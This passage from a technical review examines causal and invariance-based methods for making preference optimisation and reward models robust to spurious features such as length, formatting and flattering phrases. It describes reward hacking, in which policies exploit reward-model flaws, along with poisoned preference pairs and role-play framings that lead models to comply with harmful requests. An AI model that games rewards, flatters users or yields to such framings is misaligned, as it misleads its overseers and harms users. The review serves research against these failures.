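*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses *confounders*, factors that influence both the inputs and the choices. It uses two datasets with recorded confounders. In the first, annotators were told to seek either helpful or harmless behaviour, which affected both the prompts they wrote and the responses they preferred. The second comes from 18 Reddit communities, each with its own kinds of question and standards for a good answer.

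Their method is an approximation to *backdoor adjustment*, a standard way to remove a confounder's influence. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a context $u$, the adjusted preference is

$$\sum_u P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,u)\,P(u).$$

This weights the contexts by how common they are overall rather than for that particular prompt. Le and colleagues insert a context label into the prompt, compute the DPO loss and average it over several labels. They use both labels for the first dataset and four sampled communities for the second. The method needs no invariance penalty, but training takes more compute as the number of labels grows.

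A dataset records only the choice that people made in the original context. The algorithm uses the same winner with every context label, as if members of an academic forum and an anthropology forum would always agree. This trains the policy to keep the same preference regardless of the label. That could be wrong for harmless behaviour, because a refusal may be the better response in one context but not in the other.

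The results are modest. On held-out Reddit comparisons, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model ordered 64.5% correctly with the adjustment and 58.6% with DPO. On the first dataset, it ordered 62.9% and 60.2% correctly. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test sets probably had 256 comparisons, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about three percentage points. Le and colleagues also had an AI judge compare the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The adjusted method had a higher win rate than DPO in five of six settings. The exception was the largest model on the first dataset, which won 57.5% of the time with the adjustment and 58.2% with DPO.

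### CausalDPO's argument about amplification

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* comes closer to an invariance constraint. Its language model reads a list of items a user liked and generates the title of the next one. Each preference pair has an item the user chose as the winner and a randomly sampled item as the loser. The paper's example of a confounder is the COVID-19 lockdowns, which raised demand for medical and fitness products at the same time. A model trained on data from that period might recommend fitness equipment to anyone who buys medical supplies.

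The paper argues that DPO amplifies associations between environment features and preferred responses. It assumes that the policy's log-probability is a weighted sum of an environment feature and a task-relevant feature, and that the environment feature appears more often in preferred responses. It then derives that every gradient step increases the environment feature's weight, with the total increase roughly proportional to the number of steps.

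This is correct for the first step, when the policy equals the reference model and every comparison has the same weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also notes that DPO learns an average difference between winners and losers from the first gradient step. But this doesn't hold throughout training, because as the feature's weight grows, DPO concentrates on the comparisons that the policy orders wrongly. The weight stops growing when the comparisons for and against the feature balance. In the length example, the margin stops at 1.735 although longer responses still win 85% of comparisons.

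DPO does amplify preferences in another way, when it converts rewards to probabilities. A margin of 1.735 correctly represents an 85% chance that an annotator picks the longer response. With $\beta=0.1$, however, that margin multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer response rather than the shorter one by $e^{17.35}$, or about 34 million, so a tendency in the data becomes a near certainty in the output. DPO amplifies preferences for accuracy in the same way, but that does no harm. The amplification may explain why the paper's recommender suggested popular items more often after DPO, and rare items less often.

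### Clusters and the MMD penalty

CausalDPO has no environment labels, so it infers environments in each batch and compares the policy's outputs between them:

1. Take the language model's hidden state for each example, and map it to a shorter vector with a linear layer.
2. Run DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and sets isolated points aside, and compute the centre of each cluster.
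3. Give each example a probability of belonging to each cluster, which falls exponentially with its distance from the centre. With two clusters at distances of 1 and 2, the probabilities are 73% and 27%.
4. Measure the MMD between clusters in the policy's outputs for the winning items, add it up over pairs of clusters, and add $\lambda$ times the total to the DPO loss.

The data determine the number of clusters, which can change from batch to batch. In plots of the learned vectors, the clusters matched item popularity in a dataset of business reviews and matched time periods in a dataset of film ratings. This is reasonable evidence that the clusters capture something real, but it doesn't establish that the differences between them are spurious, since people who like obscure restaurants may simply have different tastes.

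The paper gives two theoretical results for the objective, and neither guarantees robustness. The first is that when the MMD is zero, the output distributions are equal across clusters. This is close to the definition of the MMD, and a policy with constant output would also have zero MMD. The second is that the policy still learns preferences, but the proof assumes that the margins grow without limit, which is the condition under which the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties vanish.

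The second result bounds the generalisation error by a sum that includes an MMD term, which measures how much the training environments differ from the test environments. The penalty measures how much the policy's outputs differ between training clusters, so reducing the penalty doesn't reduce the MMD term.

### Whether outputs should be equal across users

Matching the distribution of margins would work in the accuracy-and-length example because people in both environments want the same thing and accuracy is equally easy to recognise in both. The length-only policy has a positive margin on 90% of comparisons in A and 80% in B, so the distributions differ. The accuracy-only policy has a positive margin on 75% in both, so its MMD is zero.

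Users of a recommender differ in how predictable they are. Suppose readers in one cluster choose uniformly from a series of ten books, while readers in another choose uniformly from 1,000. A perfect policy gives the chosen book a probability of 0.1 in the first cluster and 0.001 in the second. The distributions of these probabilities don't overlap, so a sufficiently sensitive MMD penalises the perfect policy.

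The policy can't raise the second value to 0.1, because 1,000 books can't each have a probability of 0.1. To make the clusters equal, it has to lower the first value to 0.001. Readers of the series would then get one of its books in only 1% of recommendations.

Title length causes a similar problem. A language model's probability for a title is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so long titles usually have lower probabilities. If one cluster prefers academic books with long titles, the effect of length would count as a difference between environments under a penalty on raw probabilities.

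These are the usual problems of matching output distributions when the inputs differ. Requiring a match is easier to defend when the clusters contain the same people under different conditions, such as before and during a sales promotion. Even then, tastes may change for good reasons. IRM's condition is better suited to clusters of different users, because it allows the distribution of margins to vary between clusters as long as a given margin always corresponds to the same probability of being chosen.

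### Results in recommendation

The experiments fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested four kinds of shift. For popularity shift, the test set of business reviews had a balanced mix of popular and rare items. For temporal shift, the test set contained each user's latest film ratings. Exposure shift concerns items that users never had the chance to see. The paper simulated it on book ratings by filling in the missing test ratings with another prediction method, so this test partly measures agreement with that method. The mixed test combined popularity and temporal shift on the business reviews.

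The baselines were a standard sequence model that doesn't use a language model, three methods based on supervised fine-tuning and four based on DPO. The table shows the *hit rate*, the percentage of cases in which the correct item was among the top 10 recommendations. The last column gives the average relative gain over the best baseline on four measures: the hit rate and a score that also depends on the item's rank, each for the top 10 and top 20.

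| Shift | Best baseline hit rate (%) | CausalDPO hit rate (%) | Average relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.02 | 1.53 | 22.3 |
| Temporal | 0.55 | 0.61 | 15.8 |
| Exposure | 0.59 | 0.64 | 13.4 |
| Mixed | 0.51 | 0.53 | 44.9 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.17% is the average of the first three rows. The conference abstract of *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* gives 24.10%, the average of all four. The mixed result comes almost entirely from the top-20 measures, where the hit rate doubled from 0.76% to 1.51%. The paper's text reports a 24.06% gain for temporal shift, but the gain calculated from the scores in its table is 15.8%. All the hit rates are low, and the tables don't report variation between runs, so a difference like 0.51% against 0.53% could easily be noise.

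The ablations suggest that much of the largest improvement comes from something other than the invariance penalty. The next table gives top-ten hit rates for versions with parts of the training removed.

| Training | Business reviews (%) | Films (%) | Books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 1.32 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.47 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| CausalDPO only | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
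| Both stages | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On business reviews, supervised fine-tuning alone reached a hit rate of 1.47%, against 1.02% for the best baseline. That gap is nearly nine tenths of CausalDPO's lead. Even the model with neither stage of training had a higher hit rate than every trained baseline, which makes it doubtful that the baselines are a fair comparison on this dataset.

The other two datasets give better evidence for the method. Plain DPO had a hit rate of 0.43% on films and 0.19% on books, below supervised fine-tuning alone, while CausalDPO had 0.61% and 0.64%. DPO therefore seems to have made the recommender worse, and adding the clusters and penalty together raised its hit rate above that of supervised fine-tuning, with about 20% more training time. The regulariser also raised the top-ten hit rates of three other DPO variants on both datasets. But no ablation replaced the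 inferred clusters with random ones, so it is unclear whether the environments matter or whether any penalty that keeps the outputs similar would be enough.

CausalDPO also scored best when the test data followed the training distribution, reaching 0.79% on films and 1.77% on books, compared with 0.77% and 1.70% for the best baselines. A method that stops using a useful but spurious feature should normally lose some performance on such data, as the accuracy-only policy does in the worked example. The small gains suggest that the penalty partly works as general regularisation.

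## Reward models trained to ignore irrelevant attributes

CausalDPO infers the groups of data it compares. Developers who already suspect a particular attribute, such as length or flattery, can skip that step and train a reward model to give the same score whatever the attribute's value. A policy trained with that reward model can then gain less reward by changing the attribute.

### Counterfactual invariance

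Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from stress tests, in which someone changes an irrelevant part of an input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether the prediction changes. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute $A$ if

$$f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) \quad\text{for all values } a, a'.$$

$X(a)$ is what the text would have been if the attribute were $a$ and everything the attribute doesn't influence were unchanged. If the attribute is length, $X(a)$ and $X(a')$ might be the same answer written in 50 words and in 100 words.

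Datasets rarely contain such pairs. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The right condition depends on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. Star ratings are like this, because a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes.
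- If the text causes the label, the prediction must be independent of the attribute overall. Votes on whether a review was helpful are like this, because people read before they vote.

The overall condition holds when the attribute and the label are correlated because they share hidden causes. If they are correlated because data collection favoured certain combinations of them (*selection*), and the attribute has no real effect on the label, the within-label condition holds even when the text causes the label.

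Enforcing the wrong independence condition can rule out a perfect classifier. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and 80% of positive reviews mention food but only 20% of negative ones do. A perfect classifier predicts "positive" for 80% of the reviews that mention food and 20% of those that don't, so it violates overall independence. It satisfies the within-label condition because it makes the same prediction for every review with the same label.

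Now suppose half of all answers are accurate and half are long, independently of each other. Readers approve of 90% of those that are accurate and long, 60% of those that are accurate and short, 40% of those that are inaccurate and long, and 10% of those that are inaccurate and short. A predictor that uses only accuracy is independent of length overall. But among approved answers, 69% of the long ones are accurate, against 86% of the short ones, because readers rarely approve of short answers that are inaccurate. The predictor therefore violates the within-label condition.

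Each condition has its own penalty, based on the MMD between examples with different attribute values. In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, the penalty that didn't match the causal structure did harm.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. As with DPO, a model that favours long answers on one topic and short ones on another can go unpenalised, even though every score depends on length.

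### Causal reward modelling

Annotators read two responses and then choose, so in preference data the text causes the label. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a causal graph with this structure. They add a direct effect of an irrelevant attribute on the choice, which represents the annotators' bias. They conclude that an invariant reward must be independent of the attribute overall.

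Their method divides the attribute's values into $M$ bins, such as ranges of length, and adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\big(P_m, P_{m'}\big).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of the model's outputs for responses in bin $m$. The paper describes the penalty as applying to the model's internal representation, but the final formula applies it to the reward. Wang and colleagues also test a within-label version, which compares chosen responses only with each other, and likewise for rejected responses. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with reinforcement learning on the resulting rewards and tested for four biases.

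The *sycophancy* experiment used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure. "Yes, you are right." was added before the chosen response with 80% probability, and otherwise before the rejected one. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses on 92.7% of test prompts. The overall penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the within-label penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

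The within-label penalty did much better than the overall penalty, even though the causal argument favours the overall one. This is probably because the researchers decided where to put the phrase after the correct answer had determined the winner, so the label causes part of the text. A reward model that judged only correctness would give high scores to 80% of the responses with the phrase and 20% of those without it, and the overall penalty would penalize it for this difference. The user is also right in all these prompts, so the test measures the use of a phrase rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

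For *length*, Wang and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted their win rates against response length. Both versions gave a better trade-off than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Reward models with a larger $\lambda$ also ranked shorter responses higher.

*Concept bias* is a learned link between a topic and a label. Wang and colleagues filtered three sets of reviews so that positive reviews were all about one concept, such as food. The policy classified each review, with the correct word as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. The table averages over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the shift towards either label when the concept is present.

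| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Overall penalty | Within-label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy (%) | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy (%) | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The within-label penalty always gave the lowest bias, but its accuracy on IMDB was close to chance (50%), and a classifier that guesses randomly has little bias. The ordinary model's accuracy of around 70% is low for sentiment classification with a model of this size, so some of the gain may come from more stable reinforcement learning.

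In this task, it also matters whether the penalty applies to the rewards or to the representation. A reward model that favours the word "positive" whenever a review mentions food still gives one high and one low score to every review. Its rewards can therefore have the same distribution whether or not reviews mention food, so a penalty on rewards would miss the shortcut. A penalty on the representation could remove the information about food.

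To study *discrimination*, Wang and colleagues sorted real human comparisons that mention demographic groups into 60 bins, which gave 1,770 pairs of bins to compare and few examples per bin in any batch. They measured how much gender, race and age affected the policy's decisions on questions like who should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the within-label penalty and 0.058 with the overall penalty. When prompts only implied a person's gender, the within-label penalty raised the effect from 0.181 to 0.264. People made these comparisons after reading the responses, so the overall penalty should do better, as the causal argument predicts.

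### DIAL

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* introduces DIAL, a form of adversarial domain training that compares domains rather than values of an attribute. It is for cases where developers have preference comparisons in one domain (the source) but only unlabelled prompts and responses in another (the target).

A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, which feeds two small output heads. The reward head produces the score. The critic head measures the *Wasserstein distance* between source and target embeddings, which is the lowest cost of moving one distribution onto the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it gives a useful value when the distributions don't overlap. Training alternates between three updates:

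1. The critic learns to give source embeddings higher outputs than target embeddings. A penalty keeps its outputs from changing too steeply, so the gap between the averages approximates the distance.
2. With the critic frozen, the language model changes its embeddings to shrink that gap.
3. The reward head and the language model minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons.

The paper tests a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on four kinds of transfer. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

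| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal rewrites → original internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled safety examples → full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Parts of student arguments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the cross-language test, DIAL did as well as a model trained on labels in the target language. The target texts were machine translations of the same kinds of Reddit post, so the two domains had nearly the same content. On essays, DIAL closed little of the gap, and a simpler baseline that also trained the model to imitate good source responses did slightly better (0.562). In the safety test, the source and target had the same distribution, so the gain came from using 130,000 unlabelled examples rather than from handling a shift.

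The paper also bounds the target error by the source error plus $\tfrac{K}{2}W_1$, where $K$ limits how fast the reward changes with the input and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains' prompts and responses. This bound offers less assurance than it seems to, because the data fix $W_1$ and training reduces a different distance, the one between embeddings. Such a bound also requires people to rank similar responses the same way in both domains.

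Aligned embeddings can therefore match the wrong things, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, where matched features had opposite labels. In the odd-one-out task, if the source has a vegetable among fruits and the target has a fruit among vegetables, the model might align the embeddings and still learn "not fruit". The paper suggests using more diverse target data to prevent this.

DIAL can also update a reward model during reinforcement learning. After each pass of policy training, it treats the policy's newest responses as the unlabelled target and realigns the reward model to them. On prompts where the policy had to choose between complying and refusing, this led to faster learning and better held-out performance than a fixed reward model. But if the alignment were perfect, the policy's responses would receive the same average reward as the original ones no matter how much the policy had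 improved, because the reward depends only on the embedding and the two embedding distributions would be identical.

### Separating the attribute from the rest

Other methods try to divide the representation into a part that matters for quality and a part that doesn't. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, introduce CausalRM, which doesn't need the name of the spurious attribute. It maps the language model's embedding to a "causal" vector of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" vector of 512, and the reward head receives only the causal one. The encoder minimises

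$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{\text{causal}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{\text{non-causal}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The KL terms limit how much information each vector carries. The reconstruction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises the model if the two vectors together can't reproduce the original embedding. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary trained to predict the annotator's choice from the non-causal vector. The encoder learns to raise that loss, so it removes from the non-causal vector anything that predicts the choice.

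Nothing in this objective identifies length as spurious. If longer answers win more often in the training data, length predicts the choice, so the adversary removes it from the non-causal vector. The reconstruction term then favors keeping length in the causal vector, where the reward head can use it. Only the limit on the causal vector's information counteracts this.

Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors are recoverable, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that there are several environments, that the spurious factors vary enough across them, and that the causal factors have the same joint distribution in all of them. The training loss doesn't use environments, so the theorem doesn't establish that the trained model separates causal factors from spurious ones.

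CausalRM nonetheless performed well in experiments. Using seven-billion-parameter Qwen models, Yang and colleagues measured how often each reward model ranked the better response higher. On benchmarks outside the training distribution, CausalRM scored 85.6% for maths and 62.3% for dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for an ordinary reward model. They also grouped correct maths solutions by length and calculated the average reward of each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for a model trained with an MMD penalty that targeted length directly. Removing the adversary raised CausalRM's standard deviation to 0.13, so the adversary helps in practice, though the stated theory doesn't explain why.

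In another experiment, a stock opening phrase was added to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of each in the test data. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

Ng and colleagues give conditions under which their latent-variable method, CARD, can separate hidden factors. One theorem assumes that these factors generate the text and that changing a named attribute, which has at least two values, changes the probability of any event involving the spurious factors. CARD can then recover the largest set of factors independent of the attribute.

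The other theorem does not require the irrelevant attribute to be named. It instead uses several annotators, each of whom cares about some subset of the factors. If rewards are linear in these factors and the annotators are varied enough, the factors that all of them care about can be recovered. These are exactly the non-spurious factors only if every annotator cares about all the non-spurious factors and no spurious factor influences everyone. The method would therefore keep a preference for long answers if every annotator had it, and would discard a value that only some annotators hold, such as a preference for religious consolation.

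In practice, CARD uses the named attribute. It trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the text from the hidden factors, and penalizes statistical dependence between the non-spurious factors and the attribute. It then trains a reward model on the non-spurious factors alone. Ng and colleagues varied the correlation between the attribute and the label at test time and measured the lowest accuracy.

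| Reward model | Sycophantic phrase | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD was the only method that clearly beat random scores on both tasks. Its accuracy was still low, perhaps because the encoder builds on BERT and the decoder on GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019.

PRISM, which *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) introduces, builds the invariance into a measure of similarity. It assumes that a *group* of transformations describes each shortcut, meaning changes that can be combined and undone, such as adding and removing bold text. All the versions of a response that these changes produce form its *orbit*. Averaging an ordinary kernel $k$ over the group $G$ gives a kernel that treats every version alike:

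$$k_G(y,y') = \mathbb{E}_{g,g'\in G}\big[k(gy,\,g'y')\big].$$

Computing the full average would take a lot of computation, so PRISM approximates it with random features, which it also uses to measure the distance between two responses' orbits. The training objective uses these distances to correct for several shortcuts at once, and the paper gives a generalisation bound for it. Formatting fits the group assumption well, but length fits poorly because cutting an answer from 300 words to 50 usually loses content that no transformation can restore.

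Before these methods, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied invariance to reward functions in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from experts' behaviour instead of from comparisons. Experts reach the same goal in different ways, so a reward learned from pooled demonstrations may favour one expert's habits. The method treats each expert as an environment and applies IRM's principle that the features should predict whether a step is expert-level in the same way for every expert. Policies trained on these rewards performed better when the physics of the simulated tasks changed. The method assumes that the experts share a goal and differ only in incidental preferences, so it has the same weakness as using annotator groups as environments.

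### Attributes that nobody named

The MMD penalty, CARD's practical version and PRISM all require someone to specify what the reward should ignore. An attribute is easy to overlook, because a small amount of biased data can have a large effect. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added false preferences for bold text to 0.7% of training pairs and for lists to 1.4%. An ordinary reward model then gave the higher score to the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and to the list version 92.5% of the time. Without those pairs, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%.

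Penalising one attribute can also move the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy more confident. Developers could penalise many attributes together, but five attributes with four bins each give 1,024 combinations, most of which would be empty in any batch.

### When longer answers are better

The argument for overall independence depends on the assumption that nothing makes a response both long and good. In real data, a stronger model or a more careful writer may produce responses that are both, and Li and colleagues point out that annotators prefer detailed answers, which usually take more words. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are accurate. A reward of 1 for accurate answers and 0 for the rest then averages 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so it incurs the overall penalty. Yet this reward is counterfactually invariant,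 since padding an answer wouldn't change its score.

The within-label version is less strict. If annotators reliably choose the accurate answer, every chosen answer gets a reward of 1 whatever its length, so the penalty is zero. But if annotators also like length for its own sake, this version can rule out the correct reward, as in the earlier example with readers. Preference data probably contain both effects, so neither penalty is exactly right.

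Li and colleagues compare the two responses in each pair instead. Their method, DIR, subtracts the loser's internal representation from the winner's and trains a small classifier to predict from the result whether the winner is the longer response. The reward model is trained to make this prediction impossible. Because the loser is always subtracted from the winner, the label is fixed, so this is also a within-label penalty.

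On a standard benchmark, DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, though some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality. It removed the artificial formatting bias almost completely, with preference rates of 51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists. Accuracy rose on three of the four parts of a general reward benchmark but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the fourth.

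A Llama 3.1 model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% after reinforcement learning with DIR's rewards. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%.

### From the reward model to the policy

Developers usually judge reward models by their accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, which can be a poor guide to the policies trained with them. In their maths experiments, Yang and colleagues included two other reward models: GoalRM, which learns to represent progress towards a goal, and InfoRM, which compresses the whole representation without splitting it. They also took correct solutions, changed the final answers to wrong ones, and recorded how often each reward model lowered its score.

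| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Score falls when the answer becomes wrong (%) | Accuracy of the trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0 | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 70.1 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 29.1 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 85.6 | 86.1 | 89.6 |

The policy's accuracy was 80.0% before reinforcement learning. Training with GoalRM raised it by 8.5 points and training with InfoRM lowered it by 30 points, even though the two reward models were almost equally accurate on the test pairs. The policy trained with InfoRM often wrote truncated solutions that lacked a final answer in the required format. The test pairs consisted of solutions by a different model, CodeLlama-7B, so accuracy on them did little to predict this problem.

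The editing test ranks the four reward models in the same order as their policies' accuracy. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the test requires few resources. Unlike a test for invariance, it can also detect a reward model that ignores whether the answer is correct.

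## Equalising reward across groups and prompts in reinforcement learning

A policy trained with an invariant reward model can still learn to answer well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others, or to treat two versions of the same request differently. Some methods therefore apply the constraint during reinforcement learning itself, by penalising differences between the policy's average rewards on different prompts. This is the V-REx penalty with risk defined as negative expected reward.

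The penalty falls when a gap between average rewards shrinks. The policy generates the responses that determine these averages, so it can shrink the gap by improving where its reward is low, by getting worse where its reward is high, or by exploiting a mistake in one of the scorers.

### Group invariant policy learning

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023), Zheng, Shen and colleagues applied group invariant learning to reinforcement learning, and knew of no earlier use of it there. They built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method before GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the *return*, which is the total reward a response will earn.

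Zheng and colleagues added a small classifier to the critic's last layer. It gives each response a probability of belonging to each of two groups. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the groups' average returns, the classifier and the policy have opposing objectives:

$$\text{classifier:}\ \max\ \operatorname{Var}(R_1,R_2), \qquad \text{policy:}\ \max\ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\operatorname{Var}(R_1,R_2).$$

Training alternates between the two. This resembles EIIL, except that EIIL divides the data only once, while these groups change as the policy learns.

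The method also multiplies the KL penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the higher-scoring group. A response with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of one with a probability of 0.1. The policy can therefore move further from its starting point on difficult data than on data where its reward is already high and may reflect mistakes in the reward model.

A classifier that predicts returns well will tend to sort responses by return. Suppose four responses have returns of 0, 1, 3 and 4. The largest gap between group averages comes from separating the lowest two, which average 0.5, from the highest two, which average 3.5. The groups are then the low-scoring and high-scoring responses, possibly to the same prompts. Reducing the gap between them makes returns less spread out, which may stabilise training, but it doesn't identify features whose relation to quality is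 stable. The reported reward distributions are consistent with this, since PPO's had a long tail and the new method's was close to a bell curve.

The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 compared the responses with those from PPO using a fixed KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, with ties left out.

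| Version | Harmful requests | Helpful dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |

Most of the gain came from the variance penalty. Human judges gave similar results for the full method. DPO was more competitive on harmful requests, where GPT-4 preferred the new method in 29.6% of comparisons and DPO in 29.5%. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the new method's summaries lost to those of PPO without a KL penalty in 12.8% of comparisons, compared with 32.2% on Reddit posts like those used in training.

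### How a symmetric penalty can harm the better context

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from a more specific problem. A model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when it comes inside a role-play. They want the model's behaviour to depend on the request's intent rather than its wording, so they treat each way of presenting a request as an environment, which they call a *context*.

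Some contexts are much easier to score than others. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question about safety, but judging whether a long reply to a role-play is safe requires a person or another model. Training usually uses a model, and the policy can exploit its mistakes.

Let $R_a$ be the risk in the reliably scored context, the *anchor*, and $R_o$ the risk in the open-ended one. With two contexts, the V-REx objective is

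$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2,$$

and its derivative with respect to the anchor's risk is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial R_a}=\tfrac12\big[1-\lambda(R_o-R_a)\big].$$

If the anchor has the lower risk and $\lambda$ exceeds one divided by the gap, this derivative is negative, so making the anchor worse lowers the objective. For example, suppose the risks are error rates of 0.1 on the anchor and 0.5 on the open prompts, with $\lambda=5$. The objective is $0.3+0.2=0.5$. If the anchor's error rate rises to 0.3 and the open prompts' error rate stays the same, the objective falls to $0.4+0.05=0.45$.

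Wang and colleagues prove that whenever $\lambda$ is above this threshold and the gradients of the two risks aren't parallel, the policy's parameters can move in a direction that harms the anchor, leaves the open risk unchanged to first order and lowers the objective. The theorem doesn't establish that training would follow that direction. Gradient descent also pushes the open risk down, and if that requires skills the anchor needs too, both contexts may improve. The danger is greatest when the two contexts share little, because performance on one can then fall without affecting the other.

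Researchers in algorithmic fairness call this problem *levelling down*. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe methods that reach equality between demographic groups partly by making a classifier less accurate for the better-served group, without helping the other. In cancer screening, that means missing more cancers in one group to match the rate of missed cancers in the other. They propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

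But a rise in the lowest risk isn't always a fault. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* points out that V-REx may need to raise the risk in the best environment to generalise well, as when a network learns to use shape instead of colour on Colored MNIST. Protecting the anchor assumes that its low risk comes from real competence rather than a spurious feature, which can't be determined from the risks alone.

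A symmetric consistency reward needs another safeguard against levelling down. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises differences in how informative a model's answers are across equivalent prompts, though equally informative answers can still give different advice. Equally empty answers would satisfy this penalty, so the method also rewards informative answers and uses GRPO's KL penalty to discourage generic ones.

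### Anchor invariance regularisation

Wang and colleagues' remedy is *anchor invariance regularisation* (AIR). It replaces the variance with the squared distance from each open context to the anchor:

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_{c\neq a}\big(R_c-\operatorname{sg}[R_a]\big)^2.$$

The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when differentiating. The penalty therefore has no gradient with respect to the anchor's risk. In the two-context example, with $\lambda=5$ and the same average-risk term, the derivative with respect to the anchor's risk is always ½, so training always pushes this risk down. The derivative with respect to the open risk is $\tfrac12+2\lambda(R_o-R_a)=4.5$.

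AIR removes only the direct incentive to make the anchor worse. This can still happen because both contexts use the same network, so an update that helps with open prompts may also damage multiple-choice answers.

To combine this with GRPO, the data loader groups prompts by their underlying task. Each group contains several anchors, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and several open variants of the same request. One training step goes as follows:

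1. Sample a task, and choose some of its anchors and open variants.
2. Have the policy write three responses to each prompt, and score them.
3. Compute the usual GRPO advantages separately for each prompt.
4. For each open prompt $s$, subtract its mean reward from the mean reward of the anchors to get a gap, $\Delta_s$.
5. Add $\lambda\,\Delta_s\,r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)$ to the GRPO objective for every response $y$ to an open prompt, where $r$ is its reward.

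If an open prompt receives less reward than the anchors, $\Delta_s$ is positive and the extra term strengthens the learning signal from its rewards. If it receives more, $\Delta_s$ is negative and the term counteracts those rewards. Wang and colleagues intend this to limit reward hacking, assuming that an open score above the anchors' is probably inflated.

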